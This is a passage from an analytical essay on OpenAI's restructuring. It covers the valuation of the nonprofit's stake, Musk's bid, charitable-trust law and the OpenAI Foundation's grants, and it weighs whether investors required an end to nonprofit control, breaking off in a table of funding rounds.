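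The economist Luigi Zingales divided the value similarly on the Chicago Booth Review podcast. Setting aside investors' prior claims, he said the charity should receive all the existing value and probably at least a fraction of the value that new investment would add. Those claims are the main difference between OpenAI and Alexander's example, where the charity begins as the sole owner.

Mowshowitz argued for a much higher figure. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, written when the restructuring closed in October 2025, he repeated his argument from a year earlier that most of the money OpenAI might ever make would come from scenarios in which its profits exceeded $1 trillion. The financial columnist Matt Levine had estimated the capped claims at about $272 billion. Mowshowitz thought this was too low, but still concluded that most of the future profits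 belonged to the nonprofit.

The invented example supports Mowshowitz's reasoning, provided that the chance of extreme success is more than negligible and the caps are nearer to Levine's estimate than to several trillion dollars. His estimate that the nonprofit lost more than $250 billion, and plausibly more than $500 billion, is less convincing. OpenAI was then valued at $500 billion, including the nonprofit's share, and the nonprofit received about $130 billion. If it lost $250 billion, its previous share was worth about $380 billion, or 76 percent of the company's value, which is possible. It could not have lost $500 billion unless OpenAI was worth far more than its investors thought. Mowshowitz first assumed that the valuation excluded the nonprofit's share, and later corrected this.

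Mowshowitz also quoted a far larger figure from the journalist Garrison Lovely, who had used the economist Anton Korinek's assumptions about AGI to calculate that OpenAI could be worth $30.9 trillion, with less than 1 percent going to Microsoft. Mowshowitz called it "deeply silly" to base a valuation on this. The caps were also uncertain. Lovely's calculation limits Microsoft to less than $309 billion, while Chan Loui thought Microsoft could receive $1 trillion.

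### Musk's bid

In February 2025 Elon Musk made an unsolicited offer of $97.4 billion for what the nonprofit owned. It was the only public bid, and more than twice the $40 billion that Altman had reportedly suggested. According to Alexander, Musk also guaranteed that the nonprofit would keep a controlling share. OpenAI's board rejected the offer.

Zingales called the $97.4 billion bid a stroke of genius because it set a minimum price. Directors of a charity who turn down that amount and then accept less from insiders have to explain why. Chan Loui agreed that the board would at least have to address the bid, and noted that OpenAI's valuation had since risen. By April it was $300 billion, so a price that might have been fair in February could have been too low by then.

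Musk's bid is weaker evidence of value than Zingales suggested. Musk owned a competitor and was suing OpenAI. Alexander repeated a rumour that Musk expected a refusal and wanted to make the board's task harder, and a bidder who expects a refusal risks little by offering a high price. Even a sincere bid would have reflected what OpenAI was worth to a rival, who might pay extra to direct or slow it down. The directors could also refuse a high bid to protect the charity's purpose if they thought the bidder would develop AGI less safely.

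That last reason is legitimate but awkward for OpenAI. If directors reject Musk's money because it matters who controls the company, they accept that control itself has value for the mission. They would then have to apply the same test to OpenAI's investors and employees, and ask what the charity should receive for giving them control.

### The case for a lower figure

A good argument for a modest stake is that investors put money into a company that warned them it might never make a profit. Without that money, the nonprofit would have had a right to the surplus of a much smaller business. There might also never be a surplus. The journalist Bethany McLean, who hosts the podcast with Zingales, said OpenAI's $300 billion valuation was "a mirage" that could reach $500 billion or fall to nothing within six months. Shares would give the nonprofit something in many outcomes where the residual interest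 would give it nothing.

The investors' prior claims also reduce what the nonprofit could demand. If the threshold was near $1 trillion, OpenAI would have to become one of the most valuable companies in history before the nonprofit received any of the residual. New investors would raise the threshold.

OpenAI's need for new capital is the most important part of the case. Chan Loui, who generally wanted a high price, acknowledged that the nonprofit could not pursue its purpose if investors refused to fund the business. A reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that without the change, all of OpenAI would be worth less than the nonprofit's 26 percent stake.

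Suppose, in the invented example, that without new capital OpenAI has a 96 percent chance of being worth $100 billion and a 4 percent chance of being worth $500 billion. The residual interest is worth only $12 billion. If the change restores the cautious adviser's forecast, a flat 25 percent stake is worth $52 billion, more than four times as much. A charity in that position should take the shares if it can get nothing better.

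This is a strong argument that the directors could lawfully accept a stake well below 70 percent. It depends on investors refusing the old terms, and Wiblin doubted that all of them would. It also sets only a minimum for what the nonprofit should accept. If the change would rescue the company, the nonprofit's consent was extremely valuable to everyone else, and its directors could ask for much of the gain.

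Supporters of a low figure also cannot call the exchange equal if they value what the nonprofit gives up as if OpenAI were struggling and what it gets as if OpenAI were thriving. Wiblin raised this problem when he asked whether OpenAI owed the nonprofit the company's value under nonprofit control or its value once free of that control. He thought it was the latter.

In December 2024 OpenAI offered the nonprofit only shares, which could make a low payment worth even less. Shares in a private company may be hard to sell for years, and OpenAI needed its cash. Wiblin argued that money arriving after OpenAI had matured would come too late to influence how the technology developed. Chan Loui compared such shares to a bequest from someone who is still alive. She favoured a mix of cash and shares, or shares with a guaranteed yearly payment.

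### What the nonprofit received in 2025

The reported value of the nonprofit's stake rose after OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control. In September 2025 the company outlined a stake of at least $100 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Realignment to Give Nonprofit Over $100 Billion Stake* (2025). When the restructuring closed on 28 October, *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) valued the nonprofit's shares at about $130 billion, or about 26 percent of the company. Microsoft received 27 percent, worth about $135 billion (Fortune, 2025).

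The nonprofit also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after fifteen years. This addresses the main weakness of a flat stake by giving the nonprofit extra shares in the extreme outcomes where its residual interest would have been worth the most. OpenAI did not say how many shares the warrant covered. Whitmer said it might come close to replacing the old profit caps or might be "a total fig leaf".

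According to a later tax filing, the nonprofit held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity on 31 December 2025 and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, for a total of $167 billion. The New York Times obtained the filing, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) reproduces part of its report. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives the same breakdown. The nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million on hand.

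The share rights are presumably the warrant. If so, the warrant was worth about a fifth as much as the nonprofit's shares, which is too large to be merely cosmetic. If the nonprofit still owned 26 percent of the company, its shares and rights together were worth about 31 percent of it. That is well below the 44 percent in the cautious version of the invented example, but the example leaves out discounting and dilution, which real advisers would have had to take into account.

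Most of the increase since the winter of 2024–25 came from OpenAI's growth. At the October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, a 26 percent stake would have been worth only $41 billion. The nonprofit also bargained for a higher percentage, with help from the attorneys general. But the old residual interest would have gained from the company's growth too, probably by a larger proportion, because each extra dollar of value brought OpenAI closer to the threshold.

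The 2025 terms are also evidence that the stake under discussion in January was too small. The nonprofit eventually received a larger percentage and a warrant, even though it gave up less by keeping the power to appoint the PBC's directors. OpenAI's prospects had improved in the meantime, which could explain a higher dollar value but not a larger share of the company.

Whether the exchange is fair depends on the value of what the nonprofit gave up as well as what it received. A charity that sells a building worth $500 million for $200 million may become the richest charity in town, but it has still lost $300 million. When Taylor called the nonprofit one of the best-resourced philanthropic organisations ever, he described only what it had received. The $100 billion stake did not satisfy Public Citizen. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, it asked both attorneys general to reject the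 stake, arguing that OpenAI as a whole had been functioning as a for-profit company since at least November 2023.

There is some evidence that the 2025 exchange was fair. Jennings's advisers, who had no reason to favour OpenAI, examined the terms. Bonta's agreement is weaker evidence because, according to Mowshowitz, it relied on the board's own statement that the terms were fair. Neither attorney general published a calculation that outsiders could check.

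Such a calculation would need the investors' caps, the warrant's terms and the forecasts OpenAI gave its investors. Not For Private Gain says it would be pleased if the shares and warrant were worth roughly as much as the old rights' expected value under those forecasts, but thinks this unlikely. The group also worries about the warrant's effect on safety, because the nonprofit, which can delay a dangerous model, now stands to receive billions of dollars in extra shares if OpenAI grows fast enough.

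## Charitable work in health care, education and science

OpenAI wrote very little in December 2024 about what the nonprofit should do with its new wealth. It introduced health care, education and science with the words "such as", so it did not rule out other work. But its examples did not include AI safety or AI policy, although the nonprofit's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

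### How well the work fits the purpose

In the same post, OpenAI wrote that its mission requires advancing AI's "capability, safety, and positive impact in the world" at the same time. Under the plan, the PBC would have taken over the work on capability and safety, and its products would have provided much of the positive impact. The nonprofit would have been left with the beneficial work that the PBC did not do.

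Greg Brockman said in a 2019 interview, quoted in Not for Private Gain, that "the true mission is for AGI to go well for humanity". By that standard, only some health care work serves the mission. Paying for rural clinics to use an AI diagnostic system they could not afford would serve it, by bringing the benefits of AI to people who would not get them through the market. A new children's ward would do good, but it would not affect how well AGI goes. OpenAI did not say in December which kind of work it had in mind, or whether the initiatives would involve AI.

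OpenAI's lawyers were clearer in their May 2025 letter to Bonta. They wrote of "democratized AI" with effects in health, education, public services and scientific discovery, and said the nonprofit would have access to the PBC's technology and staff. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, interprets this access as a licence, much like a commercial partner's, rather than ownership. The lawyers added public services to the list of fields but not AI safety, which they treated as a matter for the company and for the nonprofit's oversight of it.

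When it registered as a charity in California, OpenAI (2017) said it wanted to help the world build safe AI technology and to spread the benefits widely and evenly. Grants for AI in clinics and schools would help spread the benefits but would do little to make the technology safe.

Some critics think OpenAI had also weakened its mission. In its tax form for 2022, OpenAI wrote that it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*. In the form for 2024, filed in late 2025, the aim was only to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) accuses the company of quietly dropping safety. But the newer wording matches the purpose that *Not for Private Gain* quotes from OpenAI's 2020 articles, so the change on the tax form did not by itself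 narrow the legal purpose. OpenAI also dropped the phrase about financial return, which is at least as significant as dropping "safely" because the restructuring was meant to attract investors.

### Leike's and Brundage's objection

Jan Leike led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) until May 2024, then left for Anthropic and harshly criticised OpenAI's safety practices. Within a day of the announcement, he objected that OpenAI was replacing its mission with "much less ambitious charitable initiatives", according to The Decoder. "The nonprofit needs to uphold the OpenAI mission!" he wrote. Miles Brundage, who also had doubts about voting rights, made the same criticism.

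Leike suggested that the nonprofit support AI governance, safety and alignment research, and efforts to soften the effects of AI on jobs. All of these bear directly on whether AGI goes well. OpenAI could have added them to its list of examples without changing any other term. The omission is fair evidence that they were a low priority, but not that OpenAI had ruled them out.

Leike now worked for a rival, but his suggestions would not have hurt OpenAI commercially. They were milder than Encode's demands, because a foundation can pay for alignment research without controlling anyone. That lack of control is also their weakness, because OpenAI had written in its Charter that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". A charity that only made grants, even excellent ones for safety research, would have been the kind of organisation that OpenAI's founders had decided not to build.

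Not for Private Gain made a related point about OpenAI's promise to multiply its donors' gifts, arguing that people who wanted to support general good causes a decade later had much more direct ways to do it than giving to an AI laboratory.

### OpenAI's case for a rich nonprofit

Leike and Brundage compared the mission only with the nonprofit's tasks, but OpenAI had assigned the mission to the PBC as well. The PBC would employ the researchers who could make AGI safe and the people who decided when to release it. If the PBC pursued the mission, the nonprofit would not need to duplicate its safety work and could concentrate on people a business would not reach.

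An AGI could be perfectly safe and still fail to benefit "all of humanity" if it did nothing for a village without a doctor or a reliable internet connection. Someone has to pay to bring the technology there, and health care, education and science are obvious places to start. OpenAI's lawyers gave two early examples of what this could look like: an AI tutor that OpenAI had helped the nonprofit Khan Academy build, and an app from the startup Be My Eyes that uses GPT-4 to describe the world to blind people.

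The plan could have let the nonprofit give away far more money. It gave away $2.6 million in 2023. If it had received the stake of about $30 billion that the press reported in January 2025, and had spent 5 percent of it a year, it could have given away $1.5 billion annually, more than 500 times as much. A foundation that helps cure a disease has certainly benefited humanity, which is harder to say of a board that may supervise a company for years without changing a decision. OpenAI's directors had reason to wonder how much good their supervision did after November 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman as chief executive and he returned within days.

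This argument is serious and should persuade anyone who thinks the nonprofit already had no real control. But the PBC would have had to balance the mission against other interests, and the nonprofit could have had both wealth and supervision.

OpenAI's two examples, its partnerships with Khan Academy and Be My Eyes, are also awkward for the company because they came from the business. The lawyers expected the PBC to "continue that tradition". If the business could already do good work in education and accessibility, the nonprofit's most distinctive contribution had been its control of the business. Supervising the for-profit had been most of the nonprofit's work until the spring of 2025, when an OpenAI spokesman told critics that the company was not selling the nonprofit but "doubling down on its work", according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*.

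### Whether the money could move to other causes

Health care and education are charitable purposes under American law, so grants in those fields would not have put the charity's money into private hands. It is less clear that OpenAI could spend assets dedicated to AI on other good causes.

OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation dedicates its property to "the purposes in Article THREE", according to the *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which the San Francisco Foundation and other groups sent to Bonta. That article states a general purpose, which covers anything charitable or educational, and a specific purpose of funding AI technology. OpenAI may pay for a hospital ward if the general purpose is enough, but must spend the money on work related to AI if the specific purpose limits the general one. The second reading is more natural, because the founders would otherwise have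 had little reason to state a specific purpose.

Lamerdin, the deputy attorney general who wrote to OpenAI on 6 December, seems to have read the clause in this narrower way. The Markup quotes Lamerdin as stating that the assets are "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose", meaning OpenAI's own purpose, and as referring to the office's responsibility for "assets held in charitable trust". Bonta's office also told The Markup that it protects charitable assets "for their intended purpose". These phrases are weak evidence of a legal position, because Lamerdin was only requesting information and wrote three weeks before OpenAI mentioned health care or education. Bonta's office would not say whether OpenAI had replied.

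California's courts have been fairly strict about how charities use donations. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the state's supreme court held that a charity must use contributions "only for the purposes for which they were received in trust", even though many other purposes might benefit the public.

A 1977 case, *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*, is closer to OpenAI's plan. According to Quimbee's summary, a Catholic charity formed in 1927, mainly to run a hospital in Los Angeles, got into financial difficulty. It arranged to lease the hospital to an outside company and spend the rent on free clinics in poor neighbourhoods. The attorney general argued that using the assets only for clinics would abandon the charity's primary purpose, according to the decision on FindLaw. The court agreed and wrote that "the issue is not the desirability of the new use".

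OpenAI's nonprofit would likewise have handed its main activity to a business and spent the proceeds on something else worthwhile. Free clinics are arguably closer to running a hospital than general work in education is to AGI, and the Catholic charity's articles even allowed other kinds of medical work. But the comparison is imperfect because running a hospital was the charity's stated purpose, whereas OpenAI's articles do not require it to run a laboratory. In its Charter, OpenAI says it will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others to build safe and beneficial AGI. California's decisions also would not bind a Delaware court, although the Delaware case of *Denckla* supports a similar conclusion.

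OpenAI probably could not have applied the rule only to the roughly $137 million it received in cash donations. California's doctrine may also cover money a charity earns, since those earnings might not exist without the original gifts, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Charitable Trust Doctrine*. By the same reasoning, it could cover shares worth billions.

The directors also could not simply have amended the purpose and carried on. The April 2025 petitioners objected to an earlier such amendment, in which OpenAI removed its commitment to open-source technology soon after its partnership with Microsoft began. They cited *Queen of Angels* to argue that assets from before the amendment still had to serve the old purpose. Not for Private Gain cited the same case against the December plan.

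Courts make an exception, known as cy pres, when a charity can no longer carry out the terms of a gift. A court may then modify the gift for another use or transfer it to another charity (Brody, 2005). OpenAI would have had difficulty asking for this, since it was saying publicly that its mission was achievable and that the restructuring would advance it.

OpenAI's lawyers did not really answer the argument about purpose. They wrote to Bonta that nobody could show OpenAI had diverted its assets to "private or non-charitable purposes", which responds to the accusation of private gain. They also distinguished several of the petition's other cases, which concerned fraudulent fundraising and charities that gave assets to their own members, but did not discuss *Queen of Angels*. By then OpenAI had decided to keep the nonprofit in control, so the lawyers may have thought the point no longer mattered.

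No court ruled on the December terms. They would have been hard to defend if the nonprofit had spent its money on health care and education in general. Grants that spread the benefits of AI or reduced its risks would have made the terms much easier to defend.

### Blue Cross and the demand for an independent charity

Public Citizen called the conversion of Blue Cross of California "perhaps the key precedent". The health insurer's stock went to two new foundations, one of which, The California Endowment, works to improve access to health care in poor communities. The insurer's wealth therefore stayed in health care but came under the control of new organisations. OpenAI also proposed to pay in stock, but the stock would have gone to its existing nonprofit, which might have spent the money outside AI.

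OpenAI's lawyers rejected the comparison with the health conversions of the 1990s. They argued that nobody was converting the nonprofit itself and that California had relied in those cases on a statute about health facilities, which did not apply to OpenAI. The statute did give California a power it lacked in OpenAI's case, but the general rule that a charity's assets must keep serving their charitable purpose does not come from it.

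OpenAI did value experience in running such a foundation. Robert Ross, a former chief executive of The California Endowment, joined the commission that OpenAI created in April 2025 to advise on its charitable work, and Daniel Zingale, another former executive there, convened it. The other members were Dolores Huerta, a co-founder of the United Farm Workers union, Monica Lozano, who had led a college-access foundation, and Jack Oliver, who had helped lead an anti-poverty group. Their biographies in the lawyers' letter list long careers in health, education, labour and philanthropy but no work on AI safety, so OpenAI evidently still had a fairly conventional foundation in mind.

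Before OpenAI published its plan, Public Citizen asked Bonta and Jennings to dissolve the nonprofit and send the payment to a charity with no connection to the company. It made the request in a letter titled *OpenAI's For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise*.

Public Citizen's main reason was that the nonprofit had stopped acting like a nonprofit. Directors who tried to supervise the business in November 2023 had lost their seats, and only one of their successors was an expert in AI ethics and safety. Public Citizen also thought the nonprofit could not bargain properly, because it had apparently accepted a funding round that depended on the loss of its control and so had given up its best argument before negotiations began. The group thought hiring an outside adjudicator would not have helped, because the same conflicted organisations would have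 paid the adjudicator.

This is a good argument about who should hold the money, but it doesn't settle what the money should be spent on. Public Citizen asked for the assets to go to "the charitable sector", so an independent foundation could have spent all of the money on hospital wards. The April 2025 petitioners' proposal fits *Holt* better because they wanted independent nonprofits to advance the purposes that OpenAI had "forsaken".

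An independent charity would still have profited from OpenAI's growth if it received shares in the company that it could not sell for years. Dissolving the nonprofit would also have removed the only body with a legal right to control OpenAI. Public Citizen could accept that loss because it believed the nonprofit no longer exercised any control, whereas Not for Private Gain called on the attorneys general to restore that control.

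### What the nonprofit has funded since

When the restructuring closed in October 2025, Taylor announced that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would initially commit $25 billion to two areas. One is health and curing diseases, beginning with open health datasets and funding for scientists. The other is "AI resilience", which Taylor described as practical technical protection against AI's risks, comparable to the cybersecurity that protects banks and power grids. The Foundation had already created a $50 million People-First AI Fund for nonprofits and community groups.

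The table compares these areas with OpenAI's earlier descriptions.

| Area | December 2024 plan | May 2025 letter to Bonta | $25 billion commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Education | Yes | Yes | No |
| Science | Yes | Yes | Through health research |
| Public services | No | Yes | No |
| AI safety | No | Only through oversight of the company | As "AI resilience" |
| AI policy and effects on jobs | No | No | No |

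The plan was therefore accurate about the nonprofit's later work in health care but not in education. OpenAI also adopted part of what Leike had requested, since work on AI resilience overlaps with safety research. Not For Private Gain welcomed the change.

The plan introduced its list of charitable fields with "such as", which left room for the AI safety funding that came later, but this doesn't show that OpenAI had planned that funding in December 2024. Critics and two attorneys general had pressed the company for most of a year in between, and as late as May 2025 its lawyers named four fields for the charitable work without including safety. More likely, OpenAI had decided little about the nonprofit's programme when it published the plan, and the outside pressure helped to shape it.

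The Foundation's spending has been far smaller than its $25 billion commitment. It awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, according to the tax filing quoted by Slashdot. That is four times what the nonprofit gave in 2020, but only 0.16 percent of $25 billion. The year was not a fair test, because the Foundation received its shares only in late October. But Taylor gave no timetable for the $25 billion, and the law does not set one. As a public charity, the Foundation is exempt from the rule that American private foundations must generally pay out about 5 percent of their assets each year, which in its case would be more than $8 billion.

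In 2026 the Foundation hired more staff and gave more detail about its priorities, which include disease research and reducing the harms of AI development. *Not For Private Gain* warns that the Foundation might avoid research that could expose dangers in OpenAI's own models, or respond to unemployment by paying for courses that teach people to use ChatGPT. The December 2024 plan would have created the same temptations, because the nonprofit's wealth would also have depended on OpenAI's shares. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, so most of the people responsible for its grants have duties to the company too.

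## Whether raising capital required the change

OpenAI's main reason for the December 2024 plan was that it needed more money than its structure would let it raise. It did not set the argument out in steps, but its case for handing the business to the PBC depends on four premises:

1. OpenAI can serve its mission only if it stays at the front of AI development.
2. Staying there costs more than OpenAI could raise with its existing structure.
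3. Investors who supply money on that scale require conventional equity.
4. OpenAI can offer conventional equity only if the nonprofit gives up control.

In its post, OpenAI gave some support for the claims about leadership, cost and investors. It wrote that its "pursuit of leadership in the field" could inspire other organisations to advance the mission, pointed to the sums that major companies were spending, and reported what investors wanted. It did not explain why the company could not issue ordinary shares and remain under nonprofit control. Its statement that the PBC would "run and control" the business is outside the paragraph about capital. Even if everything OpenAI wrote about money was correct, it did not show why the nonprofit should stop choosing the company's directors after investors had received their shares.

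### Does the mission need OpenAI at the front?

OpenAI had long held that it must be at the cutting edge to have any effect on how AGI turns out. Its lawyers developed this point for Bonta in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), warning that a few powerful people and companies, none with a charitable mission, might end up controlling AGI. This worry is reasonable because a laboratory with a leading model decides how to test it and when to release it, while one two years behind can do little more than give advice.

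The main objection is that OpenAI mistook building AGI, a means, for its purpose. Not For Private Gain wrote in *An Open Letter* that "OpenAI is trying to build AGI, but building AGI is not its mission". The mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, and a charity could pursue that by helping another developer, as OpenAI promises in its Charter to do in some circumstances. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain added that the mission might sometimes require OpenAI not to compete. If OpenAI raises $100 billion to catch up with a careful rival that is slightly ahead, it may bring about the hurried race that it wrote the promise to prevent.

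How much this objection matters depends on which other companies are leading AGI development, and OpenAI described them in two ways in May 2025. On 5 May, Altman told employees, in a letter that OpenAI published, that the profit caps no longer made sense "in a world of many great AGI companies". On 15 May, OpenAI's lawyers warned Bonta about a handful of companies with too much power. Both descriptions could be true, but they support different conclusions. Humanity can more easily do without OpenAI's lead if many good companies are building AGI. If the leaders are few and untrustworthy, OpenAI's lead is valuable only to the extent that OpenAI differs from them, and the difference its lawyers stressed was that a charity controlled it.

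A weaker form of the premise is believable. OpenAI probably needs to be near the front to influence AGI, at least until someone it trusts is clearly ahead. But it can't assume that keeping its lead is good for the mission regardless of what it gives up to do so.

### What it cost to stay there

In December OpenAI gave no figure for its current costs, its losses or the amount it hoped to raise. The only estimate of OpenAI's needs in the post was its 2019 figure of about $10 billion to build AGI. Microsoft alone had since invested more than that, with $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to JBizNews' *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises*. OpenAI still had not built AGI. Engadget reported early in 2025 that the company was losing money and did not yet expect to make a profit. Altman had spoken in 2024 of needing up to $100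 billion, and the October round raised $6.6 billion.

OpenAI's lawyers supplied figures for its rivals in May 2025. Meta planned to spend as much as $65 billion that year, about ten times what OpenAI raised in its October 2024 round, and Google planned to spend $75 billion. Elon Musk's xAI had raised more than $12 billion and was reportedly seeking more at a valuation of $120 billion. The lawyers chose these figures to persuade a regulator, and Meta and Google also use their data centres for other businesses. Still, Meta and Google could pay for much of this spending out of existing profits, while OpenAI had to go back to investors each time it needed more money.

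The lawyers also said OpenAI was competing for staff with rivals that offered researchers lucrative packages. OpenAI had long faced such competition. Ilya Sutskever, its former chief scientist, testified in 2026 that Google had once offered him as much as $6 million a year not to join OpenAI.

The terms of an investment by SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, are the best indication of what OpenAI could raise without a new structure. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) describes an agreement, signed on 31 March, to invest up to $40 billion at a valuation of $260 billion before the new money. SoftBank planned to have other investors provide up to $10 billion of this. The total would fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not changed its structure by the end of 2025, or in certain circumstances by early 2026.

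SoftBank was willing to put $20 billion into OpenAI even if the restructuring failed. That is three times what OpenAI raised in October 2024 and twice what it had once thought AGI would cost, but less than a third of Google's planned spending for 2025. However, SoftBank expected the restructuring to succeed when it signed, and an investor who was sure the profit caps would stay might have offered less.

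OpenAI's plans soon required more than the full $40 billion. Altman wrote in May 2025 that making its services available to everyone required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions. By July 2026 the company had committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centres, according to a report in The Information cited by Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. It is hard to see how OpenAI could have financed commitments of that size while capping investors' returns.

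These sums were partly a choice, though. Altman was describing the cost of training better models and of serving users, who wanted more of ChatGPT than OpenAI could supply. A company could in principle stay at the front of research and serve fewer people. OpenAI would reply, fairly, that wide access is part of its mission, and Altman's letter calls ChatGPT one of the most direct ways of fulfilling it. But distributing AI widely is a different aim from keeping OpenAI's models ahead of everyone else's, and OpenAI has not said how much each would cost. The premise holds for either aim, since rivals were spending at a rate that OpenAI's old structure was unlikely to match.

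### Did investors require conventional equity?

OpenAI wrote in December 2024 that investors needed conventional equity, but it cited no investor who had turned it down. In May 2025, its lawyers told Bonta that "many potential investors" had declined to take part in recent rounds because OpenAI did not offer traditional, easily understood equity, and that the money it did raise was conditional on changes to its structure.

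The lawyers wanted Bonta to allow the restructuring, and they did not name these investors or say how much money the investors had withheld. But Bonta could ask them for proof, and the public record supports what they said about conditions. OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, testified in 2026 that the restructuring was a condition of investments by SoftBank and the investment firm Thrive Capital, according to JBizNews.

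SoftBank required OpenAI to complete "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall". A waterfall is the order in which a company pays out its profits, so OpenAI had to replace the capped claims and the residual interest with shares. SoftBank would first hold rights that converted into preferred shares of the new company. In a sale, preferred shareholders get their original investment back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. If the company went public, the preferred shares would automatically become ordinary shares. Verdict reported that in October 2025 SoftBank's board approved the last $22.5 billion on condition that the restructuring prepared OpenAI for an eventual listing.

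Michael Dorff, who directs a business law institute at UCLA, doubted that the caps had put investors off. He told Engadget that a hundredfold return is exceptional, so the idea that such a cap would deter everyone from investing "seems rich to me". Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 despite a cap. In January of that year its president, Brad Smith, projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. A return of seven times the investment was evidently attractive enough, although Microsoft also received a licence to OpenAI's technology.

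Whether Dorff is right about the investors of 2024 depends on the multiple at which their returns were capped, which OpenAI has not published. OpenAI was valued at $157 billion that October. If it issued no more shares, an investor at that valuation would have reached a hundredfold cap only when the company was worth $15.7 trillion, so the cap would have cost that investor almost nothing. A tenfold cap would have applied at $1.57 trillion. In November 2026 OpenAI's valuation reached $1.25 trillion, about eight times what it was in October 2024. Part of that increase is money that later investors put in, so the return per share is lower, but a tenfold cap would already have looked like a serious restriction. Altman had put the caps in single digits as early as 2021. Dorff's objection is therefore sound for a hundredfold cap but much weaker for the lower caps that later investors probably faced.

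Investors also had reasons besides the size of the cap to want ordinary shares. OpenAI negotiated multiples separately with each investor, so two who had invested the same sum could hold claims of different value. Such claims are hard to compare, sell or list on a stock exchange, and an employee offered one as pay would struggle to value it. Engadget, which was sceptical of OpenAI's case, conceded that the structure was convoluted and found at least 11 Delaware companies registered to OpenAI.

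The investors' conditions are weaker evidence than they seem that raising capital required the change, because OpenAI had already shown that it was willing to change. SoftBank signed three months after OpenAI announced that it planned to issue ordinary shares, and an investor who expects better terms will naturally ask for a guarantee. Even the October 2024 investors agreed their terms after the press had reported the restructuring. Nobody knows what SoftBank or the October investors would have done if the board had said the caps would stay.

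Raising capital therefore did not strictly require the change, but investors were willing to pay considerably more for conventional equity, and some apparently would not invest without it. In SoftBank's case, the new structure was worth an extra $20 billion to OpenAI.

### Does conventional equity rule out nonprofit control?

Whether raising capital required the change depends partly on what OpenAI meant by "conventional equity," which it did not specify. If the term includes an ordinary vote on who runs the company, a nonprofit with a minority of the shares loses control almost by definition. If it means only a proportional and unlimited claim on the company's value, it does not determine who chooses the directors. Dorff told Engadget that companies turn themselves into PBCs all the time and that this part of the plan was uncontroversial, but he objected to what OpenAI proposed to do with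 the nonprofit's interest.

OpenAI could have argued that investors needed the nonprofit to give up control. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board had dismissed the chief executive without consulting investors, and those putting in billions of dollars might reasonably want to rule out a repeat. Some evidence suggests that investors asked for this. Engadget reported that the terms of the October 2024 round gave OpenAI less than two years to free the for-profit from the nonprofit's control. Reuters, reporting the same deadline, mentioned a change of structure and the removal of the profit cap, but the investors' contracts are not public, so it is unclear how they dealt with control. SoftBank did publish the main terms of its investment, and its condition concerned only the waterfall, the rules for distributing profits.

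OpenAI tested the premise that raising capital required the change in May 2025, when it announced that it would keep the PBC and the ordinary shares but leave the nonprofit in control. Its lawyers told California Attorney General Rob Bonta that the nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time and for any reason. The PBC would also need the nonprofit's consent for major decisions, including a sale of the company or a change to its mission.

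SoftBank, which had the most money at stake in the restructuring, raised no objection. Its finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, said the following week that "nothing has really changed" and that the company had expected something like it, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC DFW. The Decoder (2025), citing The Information, reported that the new structure seemed acceptable to other key investors too.

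Microsoft held out longer. Press reports cited by CNBC called it the main obstacle to the restructuring, but they described a renegotiation of its partnership with OpenAI and did not say that nonprofit control was the problem. The final agreement removed the caps on Microsoft's returns and let it keep a licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, though no longer an exclusive one.

The restructuring that OpenAI completed in October 2025 separated control from ownership altogether. The nonprofit's powers come from a special class of shares, called Class N, and last as long as it holds them. The agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) sets out what the PBC cannot do without the nonprofit's written approval:

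- change its stated mission;
- sell the company or its material assets;
- issue more Class N shares, or change its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of those shares;
- create new shares that vote in the election of directors, apart from some issued in acquisitions.

The last restriction matters most for the argument about capital, because a new investor cannot normally buy a vote in choosing the board. A committee of the nonprofit can also halt the release of a model, even one within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Only the nonprofit's board can decide to give up the Class N shares. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the nonprofit could sell its entire 26 percent stake and still control the PBC's board.

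### Money raised with the nonprofit in control

Investors continued to put in money on these terms, in much larger amounts. SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December 2025, bringing its share of OpenAI to about 11 percent (SoftBank, *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, 2025). SoftBank could have withheld this money if OpenAI had not met its condition. Two months later, it agreed to invest another $30 billion (SoftBank, *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, 2026). In March 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors that included Nvidia and Amazon. The table shows the main rounds before and after the restructuring.

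| Round | Amount | Valuation | The nonprofit's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | In control, with a new structure expected |
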